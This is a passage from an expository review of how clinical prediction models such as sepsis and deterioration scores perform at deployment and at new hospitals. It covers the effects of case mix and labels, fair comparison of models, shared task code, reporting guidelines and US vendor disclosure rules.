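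Wingert and colleagues think the missing inputs probably explain the drop in AUROC, but the patients also differed. The original model covered inpatients and outpatients at several sites, while the live model covered only inpatients at the larger hospital and only each person's first operation. Leaving out outpatients, who rarely die after surgery, would probably lower the AUROC even with all 58 inputs. They could check this by running the original model on past inpatients at that hospital.

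| Deployment | Retrospective AUROC | Live AUROC | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.767 | Later year |
| Corbin and colleagues, 12 models | 0.67–0.88 | 0.60–0.85 | Later years |
| *From prediction to practice* | 0.65 | 0.61 | Later period, different mix of appointments |
| Wingert and colleagues | 0.925 | 0.87 | Fewer inputs, inpatients only, one hospital |

Models that read doctors' notes have a further difficulty, because notes that are complete in a stored record may have been unfinished or missing at the time of prediction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* gives this as a reason for first running a sepsis system silently in San Diego. Another system searched 884 notes over three months for side effects of cancer drugs. It performed worse live than it had retrospectively, which *An agentic AI system enhances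 clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* attributes to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

Models in these deployments usually perform a little worse live, often by 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC and sometimes by as much as 0.08, though a few teams found no real difference. Only the Michigan team measured how much of the drop came from the data source. It estimated 0.016, with a wide margin of error.

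These examples are not a random sample, though, because teams whose models failed in silent testing may have had little reason to publish. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found only 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, with terms and methods so varied that results are hard to compare. Few teams had checked the model's output against what clinicians found at the bedside. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers still have no clear guidelines for running these trials.

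A team that reaches silent deployment has usually removed the worst leakage already, because the software can't run on inputs that don't exist yet. The small gaps between retrospective and live performance are therefore not evidence that leakage was minor in the 37 MIMIC studies that used discharge codes. A hospital could not run those models during a stay without replacing the codes or leaving them blank, so there are no live results to compare.

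A silent trial also can't show whether patients would benefit from the alerts. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends a silent trial for checking delays, missing data and performance in the hospital's own systems, and calls for a separate comparison to measure benefits and unnecessary work.

Hospitals could learn more from silent trials with little extra work by repeating Michigan's second extraction, because the research database will eventually contain data from the live period anyway. Corbin and colleagues' software already stores every live score with the inputs and times behind it, so a team could check which inputs had changed in the later data.

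## How well do models transfer when hospitals use the same definitions?

A model can do worse at a second hospital even when researchers select patients, time predictions and define the outcome in the same way at both. The case mix may differ, which can lower the AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct. Staff may measure the inputs or the outcome differently. If one hospital takes blood cultures from nearly everyone with a fever and another only from patients who look very ill, different patients will meet the same written definition of sepsis. The inputs may also relate differently to the outcome. A creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL is more alarming in a hospital whose patients mostly had healthy kidneys than in one that treats many people with long-standing kidney disease.

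The right response depends on why performance fell. Retraining can correct a relation that doesn't hold at the new hospital, but it can't make a uniform group of patients easier to rank. If the cause is measurement, including the delays and gaps in live data found at Michigan, the hospital may benefit more from fixing its data than from changing the model.

### The AUROC that case mix alone would produce

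In 2010, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a benchmark for separating case mix from the other causes. It is the AUROC one would expect in the new cohort if the model's predicted risks were all correct. Researchers apply the earlier formula for a perfectly calibrated model to the new patients' predicted risks, pᵢ:

benchmark AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)wᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is again 1, ½ or 0 for a higher, equal or lower risk in patient i. The calculation needs the model's predictions for the new patients but none of their outcomes.

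Suppose the model that had an AUROC of 0.848 in the three-group hospital moves to a hospital that admits nobody at 1% risk. The model predicts a 10% risk of death for 15,000 of the new hospital's patients and a 40% risk for the other 5,000. If these predictions were correct, the AUROC would be 0.695, which is the benchmark. However, 2,100 patients (14%) die in the 10% group, while 2,000 die in the 40% group, as predicted. The observed AUROC is 0.650.

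0.848 − 0.650 = (0.848 − 0.695) + (0.695 − 0.650)

0.198 = 0.153 + 0.045

Case mix accounts for 0.153 of the fall, or about three quarters. The remaining 0.045 arises because the 10% group was at higher risk than the model predicted. With 200 patients instead of 20,000, the same death rates would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.73 around the observed figure, so the 0.045 could easily be due to chance.

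The benchmark doesn't explain the remainder. Patients in the 10% group may have had a disease that the model doesn't take into account, or the hospital may have given them worse care. If the outcome had been sepsis, the hospital's doctors might have looked for it more often.

The split also depends on calibration. If the model had halved every risk, to 5% and 20%, it would rank patients as before, but the benchmark would be 0.676 and the remainder only 0.026. Correcting the predictions first would remove the remainder entirely, because once the two groups are given their true risks of 14% and 40%, the benchmark equals the observed 0.650. Researchers therefore have to use the original predictions, and should trust the split less when those are much too high or too low overall. A score that isn't a probability, such as PICTURE, has no benchmark until it is converted to a probability.

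*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two further checks. One is to refit the model on the new hospital's patients and see how much the AUROC improves. In the example, if the model can only sort patients into these two groups, refitting could correct the 10% figure to 14%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.650 because the groups are already in the right order.

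The other check compares how varied the patients are at the two hospitals, using the standard deviation of the model's linear predictor. In a logistic regression, the linear predictor is the weighted sum of a patient's predictor values, which the model converts into a probability. A larger standard deviation means a more varied case mix. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.19 at the first hospital to 0.78 at the second. Debray and colleagues included this kind of comparison in their 2015 framework for interpreting external validations.

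### One network, nine hospitals

Hospitals in the same network often share software and many procedures, so a model might perform similarly in all of them. Lyons and colleagues tested this with version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in nine networked US hospitals. According to the University of Michigan, the study covered more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from Lyons's team.

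| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. That spread of 0.18 is nearly as wide as the 0.19 across the four separate health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Chance can't explain it, because even the smallest hospital had more than 33,000 encounters.

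The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, with a correlation of −0.80 between the sepsis rate and the AUROC. But the correlation weakens to about −0.2 without hospitals A and B, and the model did much worse at hospital H than at hospital E, even though H had less sepsis. Lyons and colleagues also found lower performance in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These may well be the hospitals with the most sepsis, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors.

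A higher sepsis rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that these models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe illness. If so, much of the variation comes from case mix, and a different model might also perform poorly at hospitals A and B. The benchmark could test this in principle, but version 1 was poorly calibrated in Michigan. If its predictions were as inaccurate at these hospitals, the benchmark couldn't reliably separate case mix from other causes.

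The AUROC of Epic's Deterioration Index also varied within a network, from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, according to data from Edelson and colleagues that Patel and colleagues tabulate. In another study, however, it was 0.83 at both the University of Michigan and Hurley Medical Center. So whether the same product looks stable can depend on which hospitals a team tests.

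Version 2 of the sepsis model still performed differently across the four health systems after it was retrained at each one, with AUROCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that this is because of where sepsis began, since sepsis that develops during a hospital stay tends to be more complicated and harder to predict. The share of cases that started in the emergency department was 39% at Michigan, 44% at Oregon, 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory.

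Length of stay could also have contributed, since the median patient without sepsis stayed 0.7 days at Michigan and 0.2 days at MetroHealth. But the difference in performance remained when Wong and colleagues scored single predictions with a four-hour horizon, with 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth. Some hospitals seem to have patients whose sepsis is harder to predict, at least from the data this model uses.

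### Intensive care in several countries

Four public databases have made international comparisons of intensive care models much easier. They are MIMIC; eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals; HiRID, from Switzerland; and AUMCdb, from the Netherlands. Researchers have written software that converts all four to the same units and variables and applies the same outcome definitions.

In *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021) used these four databases and a fifth from Emory, 156,309 stays in all. Their main model was a neural network that used vital signs, blood tests and basic facts such as age to estimate every hour whether sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition, would begin within six hours. They left out antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure so that the model couldn't predict sepsis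 from treatment a doctor had already started.

The team trained a separate model on each of the four main databases. The models had an average AUROC of 0.847 when tested on other patients from the same database. For the external test, the team ran the models from the other three databases on each patient and used the highest of their scores, which gave an average AUROC of 0.761. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, and with the sepsis rate set to 17% everywhere, the positive predictive value fell from 39% in the internal test to 29% in the external test, and the median warning time fell from 3.7 hours to 1.75 hours.

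Moor and colleagues did not apply the definition identically in every database. In databases without culture data, they accepted a longer course of antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. They compared this rule with the original one in MIMIC, where both could be used, and the overlap was 0.69, on a scale where 1 means that the rules identify exactly the same cases. Differences in labels between databases may therefore explain some of the fall from 0.847 to 0.761.

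The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports almost the same internal result, 0.846 on 136,478 admissions, for the journal version, *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) checked whether the problem was specific to sepsis. They analyzed 311,400 adult stays from the same four public databases, using a newer version of MIMIC. They predicted death in intensive care once, after 24 hours, and kidney injury and sepsis every hour with a six-hour horizon. The largest drop in performance was for kidney injury, where a model trained on the Dutch data had an AUROC about 0.2 lower on eICU.

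They also trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth. The table compares these models with ones trained on the test database itself. For each outcome, it shows the databases where the locally trained model had its lowest and highest AUROC.

| Outcome | Test database | Trained on same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
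| Death | MIMIC | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Both models in each row faced patients from the same database, so case mix at the test hospital doesn't explain the difference. In four of the six rows the outside model was about 0.03 worse, which is a fairly small price for having no local data. For kidney injury in HiRID it was 0.143 worse. (The paper's abstract and discussion give slightly different figures for some of the local models, by up to 0.02, so small differences between rows mean little.)

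Comparing a transferred model with one trained locally can reveal a shortfall that ordinary external validation would miss. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, so it seemed to transfer perfectly. But a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that sepsis was easier to predict in the MIMIC patients, which hid a loss of 0.055 relative to the local model. They recommend reporting the performance of a locally trained model, which they call an "oracle", whenever the new dataset is large enough.

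Some of an oracle's advantage over the outside model may come from learning how the hospital's staff work rather than from learning about its patients. For example, it can learn which patients get a creatinine test every six hours, which helps it predict a label that depends on testing. The performance gap between the two models is therefore an imperfect measure of what the outside model got wrong.

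Outcome rates varied widely between databases, even with the same definitions. Kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of stays in the Dutch database and 41.7% in MIMIC. Death occurred in 15.8% of eligible Dutch stays but only 5.5% in eICU. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this variation came from real differences between patients and how much from the quality of the records. The models trained on three databases often overestimated risk in the fourth, as would be expected if they had learned the wrong base rate.

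The team also tried five training methods designed to make models rely on relations that hold in every hospital. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the combined data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but made kidney injury predictions worse in each of the other three databases. Three training databases may be too few for such methods to identify which relations are stable.

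*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance for a neural network trained on MIMIC and run, without retraining, on 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC for sepsis within six hours was 0.84 on MIMIC and 0.67 in Berlin. The Berlin result fell as low as 0.61 when the researchers changed how they chose which predictions to score, but they used the same method for the 0.84 and the 0.67, so it doesn't explain the gap.

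Differences in labels may explain some of the 0.17 difference in AUROC. The Berlin records contained no cultures, so the team inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The model also used markers for missing measurements, which the researchers acknowledge may reflect one hospital's testing habits. Without a case-mix benchmark or the AUROC of a similar network trained in Berlin, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to patients, labels or testing habits.

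### How often performance falls

Single studies like these may not be typical. In *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field up to April 2022 and found 355 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 of them (11%) included an external validation in the strict sense.

The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average in the external data (95% credible interval 0.017 to 0.064). It fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9.1%. The extremes were a bloodstream infection model that fell from 0.92 to 0.60 and a kidney model developed in China that rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on MIMIC.

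A model shouldn't be much more accurate on new patients, so the review treats large rises in accuracy as a sign that the two groups of patients weren't comparable. Some of the falls must also reflect differences between the groups. The average fall of 0.037 therefore combines real loss of accuracy with the effects of changes in case mix, which few papers described well enough to assess, and it could overstate or understate the real loss. Some of the most extreme results are probably also noise, since several teams tested their models on very small groups, in one case 86 patients.

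AUROC may also understate how much performance drops at a new hospital. The review cites a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which the AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But on the organizers' own score, which rewarded timely alerts, the models did worse than if they had never raised an alert.

Most of these external tests used the same few sources. MIMIC supplied data for development or testing in 29 of the 39 studies, and 12 studies used only MIMIC and eICU. A team in Seoul and a team in Paris may both report an external validation when each has tested its model on data from the same Boston hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that such a test gives little evidence about how a model would perform in hospitals unlike that one. Reuse is also a problem because researchers can choose methods that earlier papers found to work on MIMIC, even if their own model was never trained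 on its data.

The studies that included an external test may not be typical either. Their models may have been designed with other hospitals in mind, in which case the 89% without an external test would probably lose more performance at a new hospital.

### Should one model work everywhere?

Many researchers judge a model by whether it performs well at other hospitals. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020), Futoma and colleagues argued that demanding this too broadly leads people to overlook models that would be useful at one hospital. In their view, a model that depends on how a hospital works can be good there, and its failure elsewhere is no reason to reject it. Van Calster and colleagues hold that a good result applies only to one place and period, which implies that no number of successful tests can make a model valid in general.

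Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that local success is not enough and that a model "should be judged by its accuracy across a range of hospitals". They think it unlikely that anyone builds a model solely for the hospital that supplied the data. Their standard is fair for a company like Epic, which sells one product to hundreds of hospitals, but less obviously fair for a hospital that builds a model only for its own wards.

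The results from Lyons and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the universal view. The model's AUROC was 0.72 at one hospital and 0.54 at another in the same network, so a third hospital can't tell from an average how well the model will work there. Patel and colleagues' pooled estimate for version 1 has a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but the AUROCs at five of Lyons's nine hospitals were outside it, because the interval is for the average across hospitals, not for the result at a new hospital. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the new version on its own patients before relying on it.

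Many hospitals have too few patients for local adjustment. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) studied how well a model transfers between hospitals, using 50,106 stays from 46 US hospitals in eICU. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital, then tested it on each of the others. The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the new hospitals.

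Chance explains part of that range. Some of the hospitals had little more than 500 stays, and if a tenth of those patients died, a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 could easily score anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. The lowest result is too low for chance to explain. Calibration also varied, with observed deaths at the new hospitals ranging from 56% to 143% of the number predicted.

For the largest test hospital, the researchers compared the imported model with one trained only on that hospital's own patients. The imported model had an AUROC of 0.849, while the local model started at 0.614 and had reached only 0.796 after training on 2,400 patients. A small hospital that trains its own model instead of importing one could therefore end up with a worse model, although hospitals outside this study may differ more from one another, as the international results suggest.

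Hospitals can also take a model from elsewhere and retrain it on local records. In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* (2024), Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and length of stay in patients from 15 intensive care units in Alberta, then continued the training on different amounts of data from Boston. The retrained models performed better than models built from the Boston data alone in 45 of 56 comparisons.

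The help was least reliable when local data were scarce, which is when a small hospital would need it most. With 1% of the Boston training data, about 250 patients, the retrained models did better in only three of eight comparisons. A newer and larger model may need fewer local patients. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) reports substantial improvements on three outside datasets after a small amount of retraining. The model was developed with 951 kinds of clinical event from MIMIC, but the Swiss data had only 38 variables in matching form, so much of its input was missing there.

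### Local tests depend on local labels

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients also relies on its own labels. Such labels leave out sepsis that nobody treated, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge of theirs, so a local test can hide the cases that the hospital's doctors tend to miss.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are frail. Sepsis develops in 40 of the frail patients (20%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). Frail patients with sepsis often have no fever and seem only confused, so doctors order cultures and antibiotics for just ten of those 40. They order both for all 40 of the non-frail patients with sepsis. If the definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, the recorded rate is 5% in both groups.

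The hospital tries a model from elsewhere that gives frail patients a risk of 20% and everyone else 5%, which is exactly right.

| Measure | True cases | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 80 | 50 |
| Cases the imported model predicts | 80 | 80 |
| AUROC of the imported model | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The model would rank patients no better than chance against the hospital's own labels and would overestimate the number of cases by 60%. If the hospital retrained the model on those labels, the new model would give every patient a 5% risk. It would look well calibrated, with 50 cases predicted and 50 recorded. But retraining would have removed the overestimate, the only sign that could have alerted staff to the 30 patients they were missing.

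This objection applies much less to death within 30 days, because that label doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion. For sepsis, results from other hospitals can point to labelling problems that local data can't show. If frail patients have four times the usual rate of sepsis in several hospitals but only the usual rate in one, that hospital has reason to question its labels before the model. The difference could still be real, and someone would have to read the records of frail patients who had no cultures taken to find out.

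## How can two models be compared fairly?

The fairest way to compare two models is to run both on the same patients, at the same times, and check them against the same labels. If a hospital's doctors overlook sepsis in frail patients, for example, detecting those unrecorded cases improves neither model's score.

Sharing patients also makes the comparison more precise. If two AUROCs have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation of r, then

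SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose two models' performance estimates each have a standard error of 0.02. If the models are tested on separate groups of patients, the correlation between the estimates, r, is 0 and the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. If they are tested on the same patients, both models tend to be wrong about the same people, and r might be 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.013, and a gap of 0.03 is more than twice the standard error.

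### Six scores on the same wards

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. Three were public points-based scores: MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2. Three were commercial: Epic's Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index and eCARTv5, a gradient-boosted tree model. The outcome was death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. It occurred in 4.6% of stays.

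The models update their scores at different times. Epic's index updates most often, so the team took its prediction times and used every other model's latest score at each one. They then drew one moment at random from each stay, so a long stay counted no more than a short one, and calculated the AUROCs. They repeated this 100 times.

To compare PPVs, the team matched every score's thresholds to NEWS. The moderate threshold had the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5 (about 51%). The high threshold had the specificity closest to that of a NEWS of 7 (98.5%).

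| Score | AUROC | Lowest and highest hospital | PPV, moderate threshold | PPV, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

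MEWS has few possible values, and its closest moderate threshold had a sensitivity of only 44%. This makes its PPV at that threshold look better than it should.

The differences are large enough to matter on a ward. At the moderate threshold, eCART flagged 73,761 patients, including 13,989 of the 16,693 who deteriorated, so about one in five flagged patients deteriorated. Epic's index flagged 121,471 patients, including 13,685 who deteriorated, or about one in nine. At the high threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for Epic's index.

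NEWS had a higher AUROC than Epic's index at all seven hospitals, by 0.012 to 0.057. But comparing the highest AUROC for Epic's index (0.856) with the lowest for NEWS (0.784), which came from a different hospital, would have made Epic's index look better.

The data were not quite the same for all six scores. The hospitals had produced the Epic and Rothman scores live, while the team calculated the other four afterwards from stored records. At Michigan, an infection model's AUROC fell by about 0.016 when it moved from research data to live data. NEWS's AUROC was only 0.021 higher than that of Epic's index, so a similar drop could explain most of the difference.

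It could hardly explain eCART's lead of 0.087. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) also tested eCART live at 21 hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.834 on older stored records from the same hospitals. The main reason for caution about eCART is that Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that makes it. No independent team has yet repeated the six-score comparison.

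### How a shared label can favour one model

In earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS. Edelson and colleagues suggest that the choice of outcome may have contributed. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team, the staff who come to a ward when a patient gets worse. If a nurse calls the team because Epic's score is high, the call makes the score look correct. NEWS has no such advantage if nobody on the ward is looking at it.

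A model may also have an advantage when the shared label matches the outcome that its developers trained it to predict. Many labels combine several kinds of event, and the AUROC for a combined outcome is a weighted average:

AUROC = s₁ × AUROC₁ + s₂ × AUROC₂ + …

where s₁ is the share of events that are of the first kind, and AUROC₁ compares only those events with the patients who had no event.

Suppose one team trains a model to predict transfers to intensive care, and it has an AUROC of 0.85 for transfers and 0.75 for deaths on the ward. Another team trains a model to predict death, and it has an AUROC of 0.75 for transfers and 0.95 for deaths on the ward. Two hospitals each test both models on the same patients and labels, counting either event as the outcome. At a hospital with 80 transfers and 20 ward deaths, the first model has the higher AUROC, 0.83 compared with 0.79. At a hospital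 with few intensive care beds, where there are 30 transfers and 70 ward deaths, the second model has the higher AUROC, 0.89 compared with 0.78.

In the Yale comparison, about four fifths of the events were transfers. Churpek and colleagues had trained eCART to predict the same combination of transfers and ward deaths. Cummings and colleagues report that Epic had trained its index on a similar combination that also included resuscitation. The choice of outcome affected part of the ranking, because the Rothman Index was level with NEWS on the combined outcome but came second when the outcome was death alone. eCART came first on both outcomes, so its lead doesn't depend on being tested on the outcome it was trained to predict.

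A model doesn't always perform best on the outcome definition it was trained on. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model, trained on Sepsis-3, had a higher AUROC under the SEP-1 criteria than under Sepsis-3. A team comparing two sepsis models should therefore test both under each definition.

A later comparison at Vanderbilt shows how much the mix of events can matter. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, trained a neural network on pages, the short text messages staff send to one another's pagers. They compared it with Epic's index and with an ensemble that combined the two using logistic regression. The outcome was a rapid response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

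| Horizon | Pages alone | Epic Deterioration Index | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.802 |
| 12 hours | 0.724 | 0.773 | 0.797 |
| 24 hours | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

The ensemble had the highest AUROC each time, but its confidence intervals overlapped with those of Epic's index. The models also made predictions at different times, because the ensemble produced a score only when a new page arrived.

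Of the 5,114 events, 52% were rapid response calls, 36% were transfers and 12% were cardiac arrests. With a 12-hour horizon, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.731 for calls, 0.835 for transfers and 0.953 for cardiac arrests. The average weighted by event share is 0.795, close to the reported 0.797. Leaving out the calls would raise it to about 0.86 for the same model in the same hospital. This estimate is rough because the shares come from all events, not just those in the test data.

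### Sharing the task as code

Few teams have access to a rival's model, so most have to compare their results with published ones. They can at least use the same task. Nine expert teams built nine different cohorts from one written description, but they would have produced the same cohort if they had run the same code on the same data.

*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) used a shared framework called Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB). One part of YAIB converts five public intensive care databases to common variables, units and hourly time steps, then selects the patients and creates the labels. Another part prepares the data, trains the models and tests them. Models predict death in hospital using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The code excludes patients under 18 and stays that last under 30 hours, have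 fewer than four usable time points or have a gap of more than 12 hours between measurements.

Two other tools separate what hospitals can share from what each must set up locally. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) stores a record as a list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and, where there is one, a numerical value. ACES, the Automatic Cohort Extraction System, reads a short file that defines a prediction task on such a list. For death in hospital, the file might contain these instructions:

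1. Start at each admission to hospital.
2. Use everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission as input.
3. Drop the stay if the patient dies or goes home within those 24 hours.
4. Follow the patient to discharge or death, and label the stay positive if it ends in death.

A second hospital keeps these steps and changes only the lines that link "admission", "discharge" and "death" to its own codes. Members of the research network OHDSI similarly convert their records to one common format. Zheng (2026) notes in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* that this lets different institutions use the same cohort definitions.

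Even when hospitals run the same code, a model can have different information at each one because different data are missing. In the eCART study, every health system ran the same program, but one had more missing values for the trend in breathing rate, another for white blood cell counts and a third for mental status.

Using the same code at every hospital does not correct for differences in how hospitals record data. A shared definition of kidney injury based on diagnosis codes would still produce labels that mean different things in Toronto and at Stanford. A 24-hour cut-off will also include different blood test results if one hospital records the time the sample was collected and another records the time the result was reported.

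Everyone who uses shared code also inherits its mistakes. YAIB excludes patients who die or leave before hour 30, which is meant to prevent leakage, but nobody knows at hour 24 which patients those will be. Teams that use YAIB can compare their results with one another, but none of their figures is exactly what a hospital would get from a live model. However, shared code makes the rule easy to find and change.

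### Why a lower score may not mean a worse model

Jagd and colleagues developed a foundation model, a large model that learns general patterns from many records and then adapts to a particular task. They trained it to forecast measurements in two databases, then adapted it to predict death in a third, MIMIC-III. With 9,000 MIMIC-III patients for adaptation, it had an AUPRC of 0.436, compared with 0.371 for the same kind of model without the earlier training and 0.271 for a standard neural network.

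These scores were lower than those in similar studies. Jagd and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in data preparation, cohorts and task definitions, and partly to not using methods that other teams use to raise performance, such as giving the model extra copies of the patients who died. Their MIMIC-III cohort, for example, included only patients from the older part of the database, from 2001 to 2008, and excluded anyone who also appeared in MIMIC-IV, so that no patient was in both the training and test data. Models tested on all of MIMIC-III were therefore tested on a different set of patients.

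The paper's explanation, that the task accounts for its lower AUPRC, is plausible but untested. Running a rival's published code inside YAIB would test it. If the rival's AUPRC also fell to about 0.44, the task would explain the difference. If it stayed higher, the rival would be the better model. Until someone does this, the paper's internal comparison is the useful one, because it applies the same rules to the same patients for all three models.

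Researchers can also reuse tasks from an earlier paper. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) tested several foundation models on seven tasks defined by Pang and colleagues, including death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days. They ran the tasks on MIMIC-IV and on the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical center. Differences in outcome definition can't explain a gap between two models on the same dataset, but Jing's results could still differ from Pang's because of a different database version or choice of test patients.

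Jing and colleagues also added their own tasks, four of which predict the value of a blood test in patients with sepsis. Each prediction is made exactly four hours before the test, so the time of the test must be known in advance. This is reasonable for a routine morning sample, but not for a test that a doctor orders because a patient suddenly gets worse.

Testing two models on the same standard task allows a comparison, but it may not show how useful they are. Zheng cites a review of 84 foundation models for health records, which concluded that most of the tasks used to test them gave little insight into their value to health systems.

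### What the guidelines require

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose, to help readers see whether two papers used the same task. TRIPOD+AI (2024), which updates a 2015 checklist, requires researchers to report who was eligible, how they defined and assessed the outcome, the outcome's time horizon, and how and when they measured each predictor.

TRIPOD-Cluster is a 19-item checklist for data from several hospitals or studies. Debray and colleagues explain that patients at one hospital tend to resemble one another and receive similar care, so an average can hide large differences between hospitals. Researchers should therefore report how much performance varies and any differences in how they prepared each hospital's data. The checklist doesn't cover repeated measurements from one patient, which is a serious gap for models that produce a new score every 15 minutes.

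PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the PROBAST checklist for judging bias. Reviewers use it to assess the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Ramadan and colleagues proposed a variable-availability statement, which would help reviewers check whether each predictor was available in time.

Researchers often haven't followed such guidance. Under the 2015 checklist, they were already supposed to report when they measured each predictor, and MIMIC-III came out a year later, yet many of the MIMIC studies Ramadan and colleagues checked used discharge codes as inputs. Few of the mortality papers Johnson and colleagues examined came with published code. Debray and colleagues cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 79% of validation studies had fewer than 100 events, although a common recommendation is at least 100. These findings don't measure compliance with the 2024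 and 2025 guidelines, which are too recent to have influenced most of the studies.

Full compliance with reporting guidelines wouldn't by itself make two figures comparable, because one team may count rapid response calls and another may not.

### What US vendors must disclose

Hospitals often buy models that have no published paper describing them. Edelson and colleagues noted in 2024 that Epic had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed and validated its Deterioration Index. US rules have partly filled this gap since January 2025, but the main requirement is about to end.

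The rules apply to federally certified record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programs. A vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of this software must give users detailed information about it, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 required items, often called a model card. They include the tool's developer and funding, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the risks of these tools.

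A new rule removes both requirements on December 28, 2026, so they are still in force in early December. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, presents the changes in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The rule does not keep the model cards. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the program's 60 criteria, but it dropped 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

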